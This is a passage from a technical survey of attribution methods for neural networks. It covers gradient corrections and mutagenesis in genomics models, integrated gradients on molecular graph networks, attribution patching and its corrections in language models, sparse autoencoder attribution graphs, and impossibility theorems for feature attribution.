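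The real data came from experiments that recorded where ten transcription factors bind in human cells. Nobody knows exactly which bases a network should use in these data, so the researchers averaged the saliency maps of 50 networks and treated the average as the truth. By this measure, the correction improved the maps at positions with large angles. This is weaker evidence than the artificial test because averaging cancels whatever varies randomly between networks, including most of the off-simplex noise. Removing that noise from a single map therefore almost has to bring it closer to the average.

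The correction takes one line of code and rarely made a map look worse, so there is little reason to omit it. The 2026 review *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* still lists gradients that point outside the set of valid sequences as a source of noise in attribution maps.

### In silico mutagenesis

In silico mutagenesis replaces each base with each of the three alternatives and records the change in the model's output. It is a form of occlusion that uses real bases as replacements. Every altered sequence is a valid input, so the method needs no correction. The table compares the computation required for a sequence of 200 bases, with integrated gradients run for the 20 steps that Majdandzic and colleagues chose.

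| Method | Computation | Inputs used | Affected by off-simplex behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1 gradient | The sequence itself | Yes, unless corrected |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 20 gradients | Mostly fractional bases | Yes, unless corrected |
| In silico mutagenesis | 601 model runs | Real sequences only | No |

Each gradient needs a forward and a backward pass, while a model run needs only a forward pass. The number of runs mutagenesis needs grows with the length of the sequence, and an input of 2,000 bases needs 6,001. That is practical for a few sequences but slow for a whole genome.

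Like occlusion, mutagenesis also handles redundant inputs poorly, such as two copies of a motif when either is enough for binding. Testing combinations of changes would reveal the redundancy, but *Visualizing complex feature interactions and feature sharing in genomic deep neural networks* points out that the number of combinations grows very quickly. A sequence of 200 bases has 600 single substitutions and 179,100 double ones.

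### The 2026 audit of genomic models

Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, compared five attribution methods on three large pretrained DNA models: DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3. The models predicted binding for five transcription factors, and more than 88,000 sequences had experimentally confirmed motif positions.

The methods often disagreed. The highest average rank correlation between any two was 0.37, for mutagenesis and LIME. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT agreed best on the 20 most important positions, with a Jaccard similarity (the number of positions in both lists divided by the number in either) of 0.494. This corresponds to about 13 shared positions out of 20, which is fairly good agreement, although Zhou and colleagues interpret it as agreement on fewer than half of the positions.

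The researchers then masked positions in order of importance and measured how quickly the predicted probability fell. On Nucleotide Transformer v3, integrated gradients did best for most of the transcription factors, while mutagenesis produced the steepest fall for CTCF, a protein with a long, distinctive motif. The audit did not include plain saliency.

Motif recovery was measured as the overlap between the known motif and the stretch of the same length with the highest total score. On the same model, every method had a median overlap above 0.5 for CTCF. Medians were mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 for GATA1 and MAX, even though MAX was meant to be an easy case. For SP1 and TBP, nearly all the overlaps were close to zero.

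SP1 binds in regions rich in G and C, and TBP in regions rich in A and T. A model could therefore predict binding from the overall mix of bases without using the motif. An accurate attribution would then miss the motif, and masking a few positions would barely change the prediction, which is what happened for both proteins. The audit shows that these attributions are a poor guide to biology, but it can't show how much of this is due to the attribution methods. Scrambling the motif while keeping its mix of bases would help find out. If the prediction fell sharply, the model must have been using the motif, and the attributions missed it.

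Zhou and colleagues also surveyed 3,575 genomics papers from 2010 to 2025, using a language model to extract the details and checking 100 papers by hand. They found that 86% used a single interpretation method, and nearly half judged the results by eye. Most reported one to three successes, and only 2.8% tested an interpretation in a laboratory. The paper on gradient correction did much better, but some of its illustrations have the same weakness. For two published models, it shows selected sequences that had large angles and looked convincing after the correction.

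### Binding rules for molecules

Drug researchers use neural networks to predict which molecules will bind to a protein. A graph neural network treats atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Each layer combines every atom's numbers with those of its neighbours, and a final step, the readout, turns the atoms' numbers into one prediction.

In *Using attribution to decode binding mechanism in neural network models for chemistry*, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2019) replaced real binding with 16 logical rules about chemical fragments, such as "naphthalene and no primary amine". They labelled molecules from the Zinc database by each rule, with 1,200 molecules for each combination of present and absent fragments, and held out about 10% for testing. They trained two kinds of graph network on each rule and explained the predictions using integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline.

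Their main measure, the attribution AUC, is the chance that an atom in a required fragment scores higher than an atom outside it. For a fragment that must be absent, they reversed the signs. When several answers were acceptable, for instance because a molecule contained two copies of a fragment, they used the molecule's best score. The table gives some results from the 2018 preprint, *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*.

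| Rule | Graph convolution network | Message-passing network |
|---|---|---|
| Phenyl | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Naphthalene | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Naphthalene and no primary amine | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Primary amine and ether and phenyl | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Fluoride and unbranched alkane and (primary amine or no alcohol) | 0.67 | 0.66 |

On these six rules, the networks classified held-out molecules almost perfectly, with classification AUCs of at least 0.99, except that the message-passing network scored 0.94 on the last rule. So either integrated gradients had failed or the networks had learned rules that merely agreed with the intended ones on Zinc molecules.

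McCloskey and colleagues edited molecules at the atoms with unexpectedly high attribution scores. One molecule satisfied the rule "primary amine and ether and phenyl", and the network predicted a binding probability of 0.97, but several ring atoms outside the rule had high scores. When the researchers inserted a carbon between those atoms and the amine, the molecule still satisfied the rule, but the predicted probability fell to 0.20. They found at least one such error for every rule without a high attribution AUC.

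The next rule was based on a real hypothesis about ADRB2, the receptor that common asthma inhalers act on. It required a benzene ring joined by a two-carbon chain to a charged amine. The network's AUC on held-out molecules was 1.0, but its attribution AUC was 0.11, far worse than chance. Only the charged amine consistently had high attribution scores. The network still gave a binding probability of 0.995 to a molecule edited to break the rule, so the attributions had correctly shown that it was using a shortcut, which its AUC on held-out molecules did not reveal.

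### Telling a model failure from an attribution failure

The edits by McCloskey and colleagues suggest a general test for any case where the expected rule is known:

| Edit | Output changes a lot | Output barely changes |
|---|---|---|
| Change high-scoring atoms outside the rule, without affecting whether the rule holds | The model has learned something else | The high scores may be wrong |
| Break the rule by changing low-scoring atoms within it | The low scores may be wrong | The model ignores that part of the rule |

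The right-hand column is less conclusive, because a redundant fragment elsewhere in the molecule can hold the output steady.

The test also needs a control that edits low-scoring atoms outside the rule, which McCloskey and colleagues do not report. If a network is fragile everywhere, those edits might have caused errors just as easily. This is a real possibility, because the networks did worse on almost every rule in a larger test set. To build that set, McCloskey and colleagues altered the held-out molecules by up to two atoms or bonds in nearly every chemically valid way, without looking at attributions. The errors prove that the networks had not fully learned the rules, but not that every misplaced score was accurate. McCloskey and colleagues say they assumed that integrated gradients is faithful.

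### Comparisons on trained graph networks

Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, compared integrated gradients with gradient × input, SmoothGrad and several other methods. They tested the methods on four fragment rules from the 2019 work, the task of predicting how a molecule divides between water and octanol, and three tasks on artificial graphs. For each combination of method, task and architecture, they tried 195 model configurations and kept the most accurate 10%, all of which scored above 95%.

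Integrated gradients and class activation mapping (CAM) gave the most accurate attributions overall. CAM multiplies each atom's activations in the last layer by the weights that turn them into a prediction. It needs no gradients, but it works only if the readout sums or averages over atoms. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues improved the conditions for integrated gradients in a way most users don't. They added blank graphs to the training data, half labelled positive and half negative, so the networks learned to treat the baseline as uninformative.

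They also tested whether the methods could reveal a shortcut. They labelled molecules by whether fragment P was present, but made a second fragment, Q, appear with it increasingly often in training. As the networks came to rely on both fragments, CAM and integrated gradients reliably highlighted both. This is better evidence than a few edited molecules, because they controlled the strength of the shortcut.

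In *Improving Molecular Graph Neural Network Explainability with Orthonormalization and Induced Sparsity*, Henderson, Clevert and Montanari (2021) re-ran part of the comparison 80 times per combination, though without integrated gradients. On graph convolutional networks, CAM had an attribution AUC of 0.989 for benzene but only 0.621 for "amine and ether and benzene". Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last layer in place of the output weights, scored 0.678 and 0.475 on the same tasks. Random scores reached 0.614 on benzene, close to Grad-CAM's 0.678, probably because the test accepts the best of several answers.

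Saliency and integrated gradients rank in the opposite order on a newer benchmark, *B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025), which uses 50,000 drug-like molecules and seven tasks, ranging from finding a boron atom to counting rings. The table gives averages over the tasks for the most accurate type of network tested. The middle column is the chance that a relevant atom is ranked above an irrelevant one. For molecules where no atom should stand out, the last column gives the share in which none did.

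| Method | Finds the relevant atoms | Singles out no atom when none matters |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Saliency | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Gradient × input | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.69 |

GNNExplainer, which learns a mask over the graph, was barely better than chance at finding the relevant atoms. Results also varied widely between tasks, and those involving rings were the hardest. In the middle column, the standard deviation between tasks was 0.17 for saliency and 0.27 for integrated gradients.

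Proszewska and colleagues say that the networks' F1 scores, a measure of accuracy, exceeded 98% on every task, but their results show about 93% on two of the seven tasks, one of which involves detecting large rings. They acknowledge that a network may not use the intended fragment.

### Hand-set molecular networks

Danel and Rymarczyk later helped build a benchmark that removes this doubt. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of 14 graph networks by hand, much as Hao did for LSTMs. Each network detects one chemical fragment, and none made an error when tested on millions of real molecules. In these networks, an atom whose inputs are all zero can neither send nor receive messages, so the all-zero baseline represents a molecule with nothing in it.

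For each atom i, the network computes a number pᵢ that is positive only if the fragment is present at that atom. Matuszek and colleagues tried two readouts:

- **Maximum:** the largest pᵢ.
- **Product:** 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, with a ReLU around each bracket and around the whole expression.

Both readouts are positive exactly when at least one pᵢ is, so they give the same classification, but integrated gradients did much better with the product. It ranked every fragment atom above every other atom, in every positive molecule tested, for 11 of the 14 networks with the product readout and for only one with the maximum. A likely reason is that a maximum passes the gradient only to the atom with the largest pᵢ, so a second copy of the fragment can receive no attribution.

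Saliency ranked the atoms perfectly for one network with the maximum readout and for none with the product readout. For a molecule with one copy of the fragment, the product readout reduces to 1 − ReLU(1 − p), the earlier example of saturation. Sampled Shapley values ranked the atoms perfectly for two networks with either readout. One misplaced atom in thousands of molecules is enough to make a ranking imperfect.

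These results don't contradict the 2025 benchmark. The hand-set networks saturate by design, which puts saliency at a disadvantage, while trained networks may keep a useful gradient at the input. The ranking of the two methods depends on the network, and even on its readout, so neither benchmark justifies preferring one method for chemistry in general.

Integrated gradients also made clear mistakes on the hand-set networks. In one molecule, it gave a carbon in an irrelevant ring a higher score than the NH₂ group the network was detecting. Matuszek and colleagues then built another network that detected its fragment reliably but made integrated gradients spread its scores across the whole molecule. They don't claim that trained networks behave this way, but the example limits McCloskey and colleagues' 2019 conclusion that an attribution can be more trustworthy than the model. McCloskey and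 colleagues' ADRB2 test used attribution to expose a faulty network, but here the attribution is wrong about a network that works. A user who saw only high accuracy and misplaced scores would have to edit the molecules or read the weights to tell which case they had.

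## Inside language models, where attention saturates and features switch on and off

Activation patching and attribution patching, introduced earlier for transformers with known circuits, also apply to ordinary language models. The components they score include neurons and attention heads, which move information between words. The two runs use prompts that differ in one respect, such as a name. If a component's activation is a in the first run and a′ in the second, activation patching measures the change in some output L, often the gap between the model's scores for a right and a wrong answer:

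effect = L(with a replaced by a′) − L(with a)

Activation patching is occlusion with a replacement value that the model itself produced, and it takes one model run per component. In AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient in the first run:

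estimate = (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. Researchers often use it as a filter, ranking every component by its estimated effect and then running actual patching on only the top ones. This exposes estimates that are too large, but it misses components whose estimates are wrongly close to zero, because those are never checked.

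### A saturated attention weight

Attention produces many such misses. An attention head compares one word's query vector with the key vector of each word it can attend to, which gives each of those words a score. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, that word's weight is a sigmoid of its score relative to the other words' scores.

At a relative score of −6, the attention weight is 0.0025. If patching raises the score by 10, to 4, the weight rises to 0.98. The slope of the sigmoid at −6 is 0.0025 × (1 − 0.0025), or about 0.0025, so the gradient estimate of the rise is only 0.025. That is about a fortieth of the true change, which makes the estimated effect on the model's answer too small as well.

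The size and direction of the error depend on where the score starts:

| Relative score | True change in weight | One gradient | Average of five gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 → 4 | +0.98 | +0.025 | +0.99 |
| 4 → −6 | −0.98 | −0.18 | −0.96 |
| 0 → 10 | +0.50 | +2.50 | +0.25 |

In the last row, the gradient implies an impossible final weight of 3. Averaging five evenly spaced gradients, as integrated gradients does, nearly corrects the estimates in the first two rows. It recovers only half of the change in the third, because most of that change happens before the first sample point.

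Kramár and colleagues' method, AtP*, recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after it:

estimate = (patched attention weights − original weights) · ∂L/∂(attention weights)

In the example, computing the softmax exactly gives the true rise of 0.98. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In Pythia-12B, an open research model, attribution patching ranked some important components too low. Many of these were queries and keys whose attention weights changed a lot, and the exact softmax corrected many of their ranks.

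AtP* also addresses cancellation, which occurs when a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, for a total of 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, which is 20 times too small. AtP* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. The effects are unlikely to nearly cancel by accident in every repetition. The extra passes reduce the method's speed advantage on deep models.

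### How accurate the estimates are

In an early check of attribution patching, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared estimated and real effects for the connections in a small transformer that completes Python documentation (*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*). The R² was 0.27, so the estimates explained about a quarter of the variation in the real effects. The fitted line had a slope of 0.531, which they took to mean that attribution patching makes effects look twice as large as they are. But noise alone can produce that slope, because a least-squares line between two sets of numbers with the same spread has a slope equal to their correlation, which here is √0.27, or 0.52.

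Despite the weak agreement, the estimates on average recovered known circuits better than ACDC, a slower method that actually patches the connections. Apparently, ranking connections correctly requires less accuracy than measuring their effects.

Syed and colleagues also found that every estimate is zero when L is the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions after patching, a measure some researchers use. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero when nothing has changed, so the original run is at a minimum, where the gradient is zero. *Beyond Patching* describes a variant that uses the KL divergence but averages gradients along a path, most of which lies away from the minimum.

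#### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series. If δ = a′ − a and H is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to a, the corrected estimate is

∂L/∂a · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Computing the new term takes one more backward pass and doesn't require building H. The correction assumes that the second derivatives don't change abruptly between a and a′. Softmax and the smooth activation functions in most language models meet this condition, but ReLU and functions with jumps do not. Zhang and Wang estimated a bound on the remaining error from three points on each path, and it held for 82% of the cases they checked in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B.

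A single correction can still fail badly when the change is large. It raises the estimate from 0.025 to only 0.15 for the attention score that rises from −6 to 4, and it changes nothing for the score that rises from 0 to 10, because the sigmoid has no curvature at 0. Zhang and Wang therefore also split δ into several steps and correct each one.

The table gives their results for attention heads. The error is the average over the five heads with the largest real effects, expressed as a percentage of the range of real effects. The names task is to complete sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, and the facts task is to complete factual statements.

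| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five corrections | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

Five corrections take as many backward passes as ten steps of integrated gradients. With equal numbers of passes, the two methods are nearly equal in accuracy; they tied on seven of nine tasks, and the corrections did better on the other two. Zhang and Wang report that a single correction on attention heads gives a gain of 72–90%, but their main results show a gain above 65% on only one of 14 tasks.

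Curvature is unlikely to explain the large errors on facts. These tests move one head's activation along a straight line from a to a′, so completeness guarantees that the average gradient converges to the real patching effect. On Gemma, the two multi-step methods agree to within 0.1 points, yet both are off by about 40%. On Pythia, the error was still above 17% with about four times as much computation. One possible cause is that the measured intervention differed slightly from the one whose effect the gradients estimated.

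Zhang and Wang's reliability score may be more useful than their correction. It divides the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate, so it needs no real patching. For the attention score that starts at −6, the ratio is about 5, far above their threshold of 0.3, even though the correction is poor there. On Pythia-410M, the threshold flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large. In GPT-2, it flagged a head that ranked 7th by real effect but 27th by attribution patching.

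Zhang and Wang argue that fixes such as AtP* fall short because most of the error arises further downstream. In their tests, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the individual component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. This is good evidence against using a component's own curvature to correct its estimate, but weaker evidence against AtP*, which recomputes the softmax instead. Zhang and Wang also left AtP* out of their main comparison.

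#### A few real measurements

Another way to correct the estimates is to actually patch a few components and use the errors this reveals. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the test error on GPT-2. Each component's error also tended to recur across prompts, and many errors on a single prompt had the same sign.

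For a single prompt, their method patches a small sample of components, spread evenly from low to high estimates, and finds the median error of those estimates. It adds this median to every unchecked estimate and uses its remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates. With 256 measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when the same computing time was used only to check the largest estimates. On Qwen3-32B, where 256 measurements cover about 1% of a layer's neurons, the error was 14% to 18% lower.

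The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the components with the largest estimates instead, the shift made the results worse in eight of nine settings. The method also can't correct the estimate for an individual saturated component. Its tiny estimate makes it one of the last to be checked, and a shift shared by thousands of neurons won't account for the effect that its own estimate misses.

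Corrections learned on earlier prompts can reveal such a component if its error recurs. They reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on facts, without patching the new prompts. But on one Qwen model, corrections for the names task increased the error by 52%. Where corrections help, they save computation only after an estimated 500 to 2,700 prompts.

### Averaging gradients between two prompts

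*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced EAP-IG, a version of attribution patching that averages gradients as the input changes gradually from one prompt to another. A second version changes each layer's internal values instead, which multiplies the computation by the number of layers.

Changing the whole input moves every component at once, so using more steps doesn't make the averaged gradient converge to the effect of patching one component. When both values in the earlier example x₁x₂ fall from 1 to 0, the averaged gradient gives each −½, but patching either one alone lowers the output by 1. For min(1, x₁ + x₂), the averaged gradient again gives each −½, but patching either one alone changes nothing, so the averaged gradient detects redundant components that real patching misses.

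This can be an advantage when the goal is to find a circuit that works with everything else switched off. *MIB* tests for this on ordinary language models by keeping the highest-scoring connections and replacing all others with their values from another prompt. A faithfulness of 0 means the circuit does no better than a model with everything replaced, and 1 means it favors the right answer as strongly as the full model does. The benchmark averages the distance from 1 over circuits of many sizes, so lower is better in the table. The averaged methods used five steps.

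| Model and task | Random | Single gradient | Averaged over inputs | Averaged over activations | Real patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, names | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, colour quiz | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, easy science | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hard science | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 | not run |
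| Average of all 11 pairings | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 | |

On this measure, averaging over inputs is barely better than a single gradient, and without one pairing, Qwen on names, it would be slightly worse. The benchmark's other measure gives higher scores to circuits that prefer the right answer more strongly, even beyond the full model's preference. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) gives results on this measure for the same 11 pairings. Averaging over inputs scores higher on all of them, with a mean of 1.56 against 0.93 for the single gradient. So averaging seems to help most in finding the components that push towards the right answer.

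Teams in the competition they describe improved on these scores mainly by combining methods. One team raised the second measure for GPT-2 on names from 1.85 to 2.43 by averaging the scores from the single gradient, both kinds of EAP-IG and a trained pruning method. Another team removed connections whose scores were positive on some samples of prompts and negative on others.

A large patching effect can also mislead when a method has searched for it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) studies methods that learn which direction within an activation to patch. In a small Qwen model reading film reviews, patching one learned direction moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole activation. To first order, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so the rest of the activation must have pushed the answer back by about twice the whole effect.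 The learned direction had a large effect because training rewarded large effects, so the size of the effect doesn't show that the direction carries the information more cleanly.

### Sparse autoencoders and their cutoffs

Attention saturates smoothly, so enough gradients can recover the change. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for reading a model's activations, often contain true jumps. An autoencoder of this kind writes an activation as a weighted sum of learned directions, called features, which researchers hope correspond to recognisable concepts. Its encoder gives each feature a score, and a rule turns the scores into weights, called coefficients, most of which are zero. Three rules are common:

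- **ReLU** keeps every positive score.
- **JumpReLU** keeps a score only if it exceeds that feature's own threshold.
- **TopK** keeps the k largest positive scores.

The ReLU rule has a kink, because a feature's coefficient starts from zero when it switches on, while the other two rules have jumps. With a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5, raising the score from 0.49 to 0.51 takes the coefficient from 0 to 0.51. If the score goes from 0 to 1, integrated gradients averages a slope of 0 over the first half of the path and 1 over the second. It gives 0.5 instead of 1 because it misses the jump of 0.5 at the threshold.

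Under TopK, features also compete. Suppose k = 1 and two features have scores of 1.00 and 0.95, so their coefficients are 1.00 and 0. Adding 0.10 to the second score makes it 1.05, and the features swap:

| | First coefficient | Second coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.00 | 0 |
| After | 0 | 1.05 |
| True change | −1.00 | +1.05 |
| Change predicted by the gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Change predicted by averaged gradients | 0 | +0.05 |

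The gradient gives a predicted change of zero because the second feature is off, and a tiny increase in its score leaves it off. The second-order correction adds nothing, since every higher derivative is also zero. The averaged gradient includes only the coefficient's rise from 1.00 to 1.05 in the second half of the path, where the second feature is on, and omits the swap, as it does any jump.

As with other opposite jumps, the completeness gap can fail to reveal the error. If the output is the sum of the two coefficients, the averaged gradients account for its full rise from 1.00 to 1.05. But if the output is twice the first coefficient minus the second, it falls from 2.00 to −1.05, while the averaged gradients predict a fall of only 0.05.

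#### Why training gradients don't settle the matter

Developers face the same zero gradients when they train a model that contains a jump. They often use a surrogate gradient, which replaces the jump's derivative in the backward pass with that of a smoother function. Attributions computed with a surrogate gradient depend on the chosen width of the smoothing.

If a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 1.00 and its score rises from 0.95 to 1.05, its output jumps from 0 to 1.05. A surrogate gradient that spreads the jump evenly over a window of width 0.2 around the threshold has a slope of 5 at 0.95, so it predicts a change of 0.5. A width of 0.12 gives 0.83, and a width of 0.08 gives 0 because 0.95 lies outside the window. Repeated updates can make up for such errors in training, as in the robotics tests, but a single attribution has no later updates to correct it.

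Integrating the surrogate across the whole window would recover the full jump, but only if the path crosses the entire window and has enough samples inside it. If the threshold is known, a program can add the jump directly, as TreeIG does. Otherwise, a substitute gradient needs its own test. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests relevance patching, which changes the rules of the backward pass. The paper uses it in place of the ordinary gradient in two of the best methods on MIB and scores the resulting circuits.

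### The margin graph

In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) measured how often these jumps occur and proposed a remedy. Researchers use attribution graphs to predict how changing a feature at one layer would change the features at the next. Each entry is the derivative of a next-layer encoder score with respect to an earlier coefficient. The standard graph multiplies these derivatives by the size of the change but applies the result only to features that were already on.

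The margin graph uses the same derivatives. It adds the predicted change to every feature's score, including features that are off, and then applies the TopK rule again. A feature's margin is how far its score must move before the feature switches on or off. In the two-feature example, the second feature has a margin of 0.05 and its score moves by 0.10, so the margin graph predicts the swap exactly. Li proves that the prediction is always exact if the part of the model between the two layers responds linearly to the change.

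The tests used the small models Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, with five public pairs of TopK autoencoders, one public ReLU pair and eight pairs that Li trained. The public Pythia-70M autoencoders keep 16 of 32,768 features at a time. Li scaled down the active features one at a time at 512 positions in ordinary text and recomputed the next layer's coefficients for comparison.

Across the public TopK pairs, zeroing one feature changed which features were on at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that switched accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in the coefficients. On the ReLU pair, 69% of interventions switched some feature, but those features accounted for only 5% of the squared change. The gap reflects the fact that a TopK coefficient jumps when its feature switches, whereas a ReLU coefficient changes continuously with a kink at zero, though the ReLU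 pair was also trained differently.

The table gives the median size of each graph's error divided by the size of the true change. Predicting no change would score 1.

| Model and layers | Feature zeroed: standard | Feature zeroed: margin | Feature cut by 10%: standard | Feature cut by 10%: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 3 to 4 | 0.739 | 0.121 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-70M, 1 to 2 | 0.803 | 0.073 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
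| Pythia-160M, 6 to 7 | 0.774 | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Li's autoencoders, Pythia-70M, 3 to 4 | 0.842 | 0.050 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| ReLU, Pythia-70M, 3 to 4 | 0.075 | 0.022 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

When a feature is zeroed, the standard graph predicts the effect only slightly better than assuming no change, except on the ReLU pair. When a feature is reduced by 10%, few features switch on or off, and both graphs predict the effect well.

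Better gradients barely reduce the error unless the method also repeats the selection. On Li's autoencoders, with the three sizes of intervention pooled, the standard graph's error was 0.786. Recomputing the softmax exactly, much as AtP* does, reduced it only to 0.783. Repeating the selection cut it to 0.017 with the single gradient and to 0.013 with the exact softmax. Integrated gradients with five gradients per intervention, followed by a new selection, had an error of 0.0000088. The encoder scores change smoothly, so five gradients predict them almost perfectly, and the selection causes nearly all the difficulty. Generalized Integrated Gradients separates smooth changes from jumps in a similar way.

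Whether a feature switches on depends on both its margin and its predicted change. Given the number of features that would switch on in Pythia-70M, the margin graph identified the right ones 85% of the time. Choosing the features with the smallest margins was right 43% of the time, and choosing those with the largest predicted rise was right 3%, because most features start far below the cutoff.

The margin graph loses its advantage when many features change at once. When Li zeroed all 16 active features on Pythia-70M, the margin graph's error was 0.670, compared with 0.631 for the standard graph. Integrated gradients with a new selection still had an error of at most 0.124.

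Running the model again was also faster than using the margin graph. For 48 interventions at one position on a data-centre GPU, exact recomputation took 2.9 milliseconds, compared with 10.3 for the margin graph. Li recommends recomputation to anyone who needs only the changed coefficients. The tests covered only single steps between neighbouring layers of two small models. They did not include JumpReLU autoencoders, although the margin graph extends to them.

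#### Better coefficients, worse predictions of the output

Li then put each graph's predicted coefficients back into Pythia-70M to see how well they predicted the model's preference for a singular or plural verb. The margin graph's average error was 0.285, worse than both the standard graph's 0.146 and the 0.237 from predicting no change.

The jump comes from the autoencoder. In the two-feature example, a change of 0.10 in one score replaces 1.00 of one direction with 1.05 of another. If the directions are perpendicular, the reconstructed activation moves by 1.45, although the model's own activation may hardly have moved. An autoencoder never reproduces an activation perfectly, and the part it leaves out changes in the opposite direction to compensate. Li's test held that part fixed, so the model received the exaggerated change. On the public TopK pairs, the typical change from switching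 features was 1.25 to 1.72 times the real change in the activation.

The standard graph's zeros are therefore wrong about the autoencoder's coefficients but can be a better guide to the model's behaviour. Researchers should select features again to predict which ones will switch on, but work with the activations themselves to predict what the model will do. Working with activations was also more accurate when Li predicted features two layers ahead. Converting the intermediate result into coefficients and back gave errors of 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph, while carrying the activation's change through both steps gave an error of 0.053.

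#### Comparing two training runs

Researchers also compare attribution graphs from autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point, to see which findings are stable. Li translated one run's graph into another's by writing each feature direction as a combination of up to 32 directions from the other run. The translation reproduced 57% of the whole graph's squared size, compared with 22% when each feature could match only one from the other run.

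For the features that were on in the first run, the translation reproduced 85% when it could use every feature in the second run, but only 47% when limited to those that were on. Most of the loss came from features that narrowly missed the cutoff. Restoring the 10% of unselected features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while restoring a random 10% recovered 11%. Two runs with much the same connections can therefore produce graphs that look different, because small differences in the scores put different features above the cutoff.

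## What the theorems allow a user to conclude

In the cases so far, attributions could be compared with answers that were known or checkable. A user explaining a real model usually has no such answer and treats the scores as evidence about the model. For example, a loan applicant who sees a positive score for income may conclude that earning more would help. Several theorems state when a score supports such a conclusion, given what the user already knows about the model.

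### A test between two behaviours

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) treats the applicant's question as a statistical test. The user picks one input, a small range around its current value, and two ways the output could behave in that range, such as rising and falling. The user then has to decide which behaviour the model has from the attribution scores alone. Any decision rule is allowed, including one that involves chance.

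For each behaviour, the test's success rate is its lowest rate over all the models that behave that way. Any rule that ignores the scores has rates that add up to 100%. For example, tossing a coin gives 50% and 50%, and always answering "rising" gives 100% and 0%.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule can exceed that total if the attribution method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of functions of one input each, an input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value are both complete and linear. The theorem also requires that the baseline lie outside the range in question, and that the class of possible models include functions that follow either behaviour inside the range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the condition on the model class.

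One input is enough to see why. The functions below all have a baseline of 0 and an input of 1.

| Function | Integrated gradients | Slope at the input | Output at 1 | Output at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| min(1, 2x) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| min(3x, 2 − x) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| max(−2x, 2x − 2) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 |

The third function has a slope of 3 on the first half of the path and −1 on the second half, which averages to 1. It therefore gets the same score as the first function, x, even though the third function is falling at the input and x is rising. If a rule outputs "falling" with probability p whenever the score is 1, it is right with probability p on the third function and 1 − p on the first, so the two rates add up to 100% for any p.

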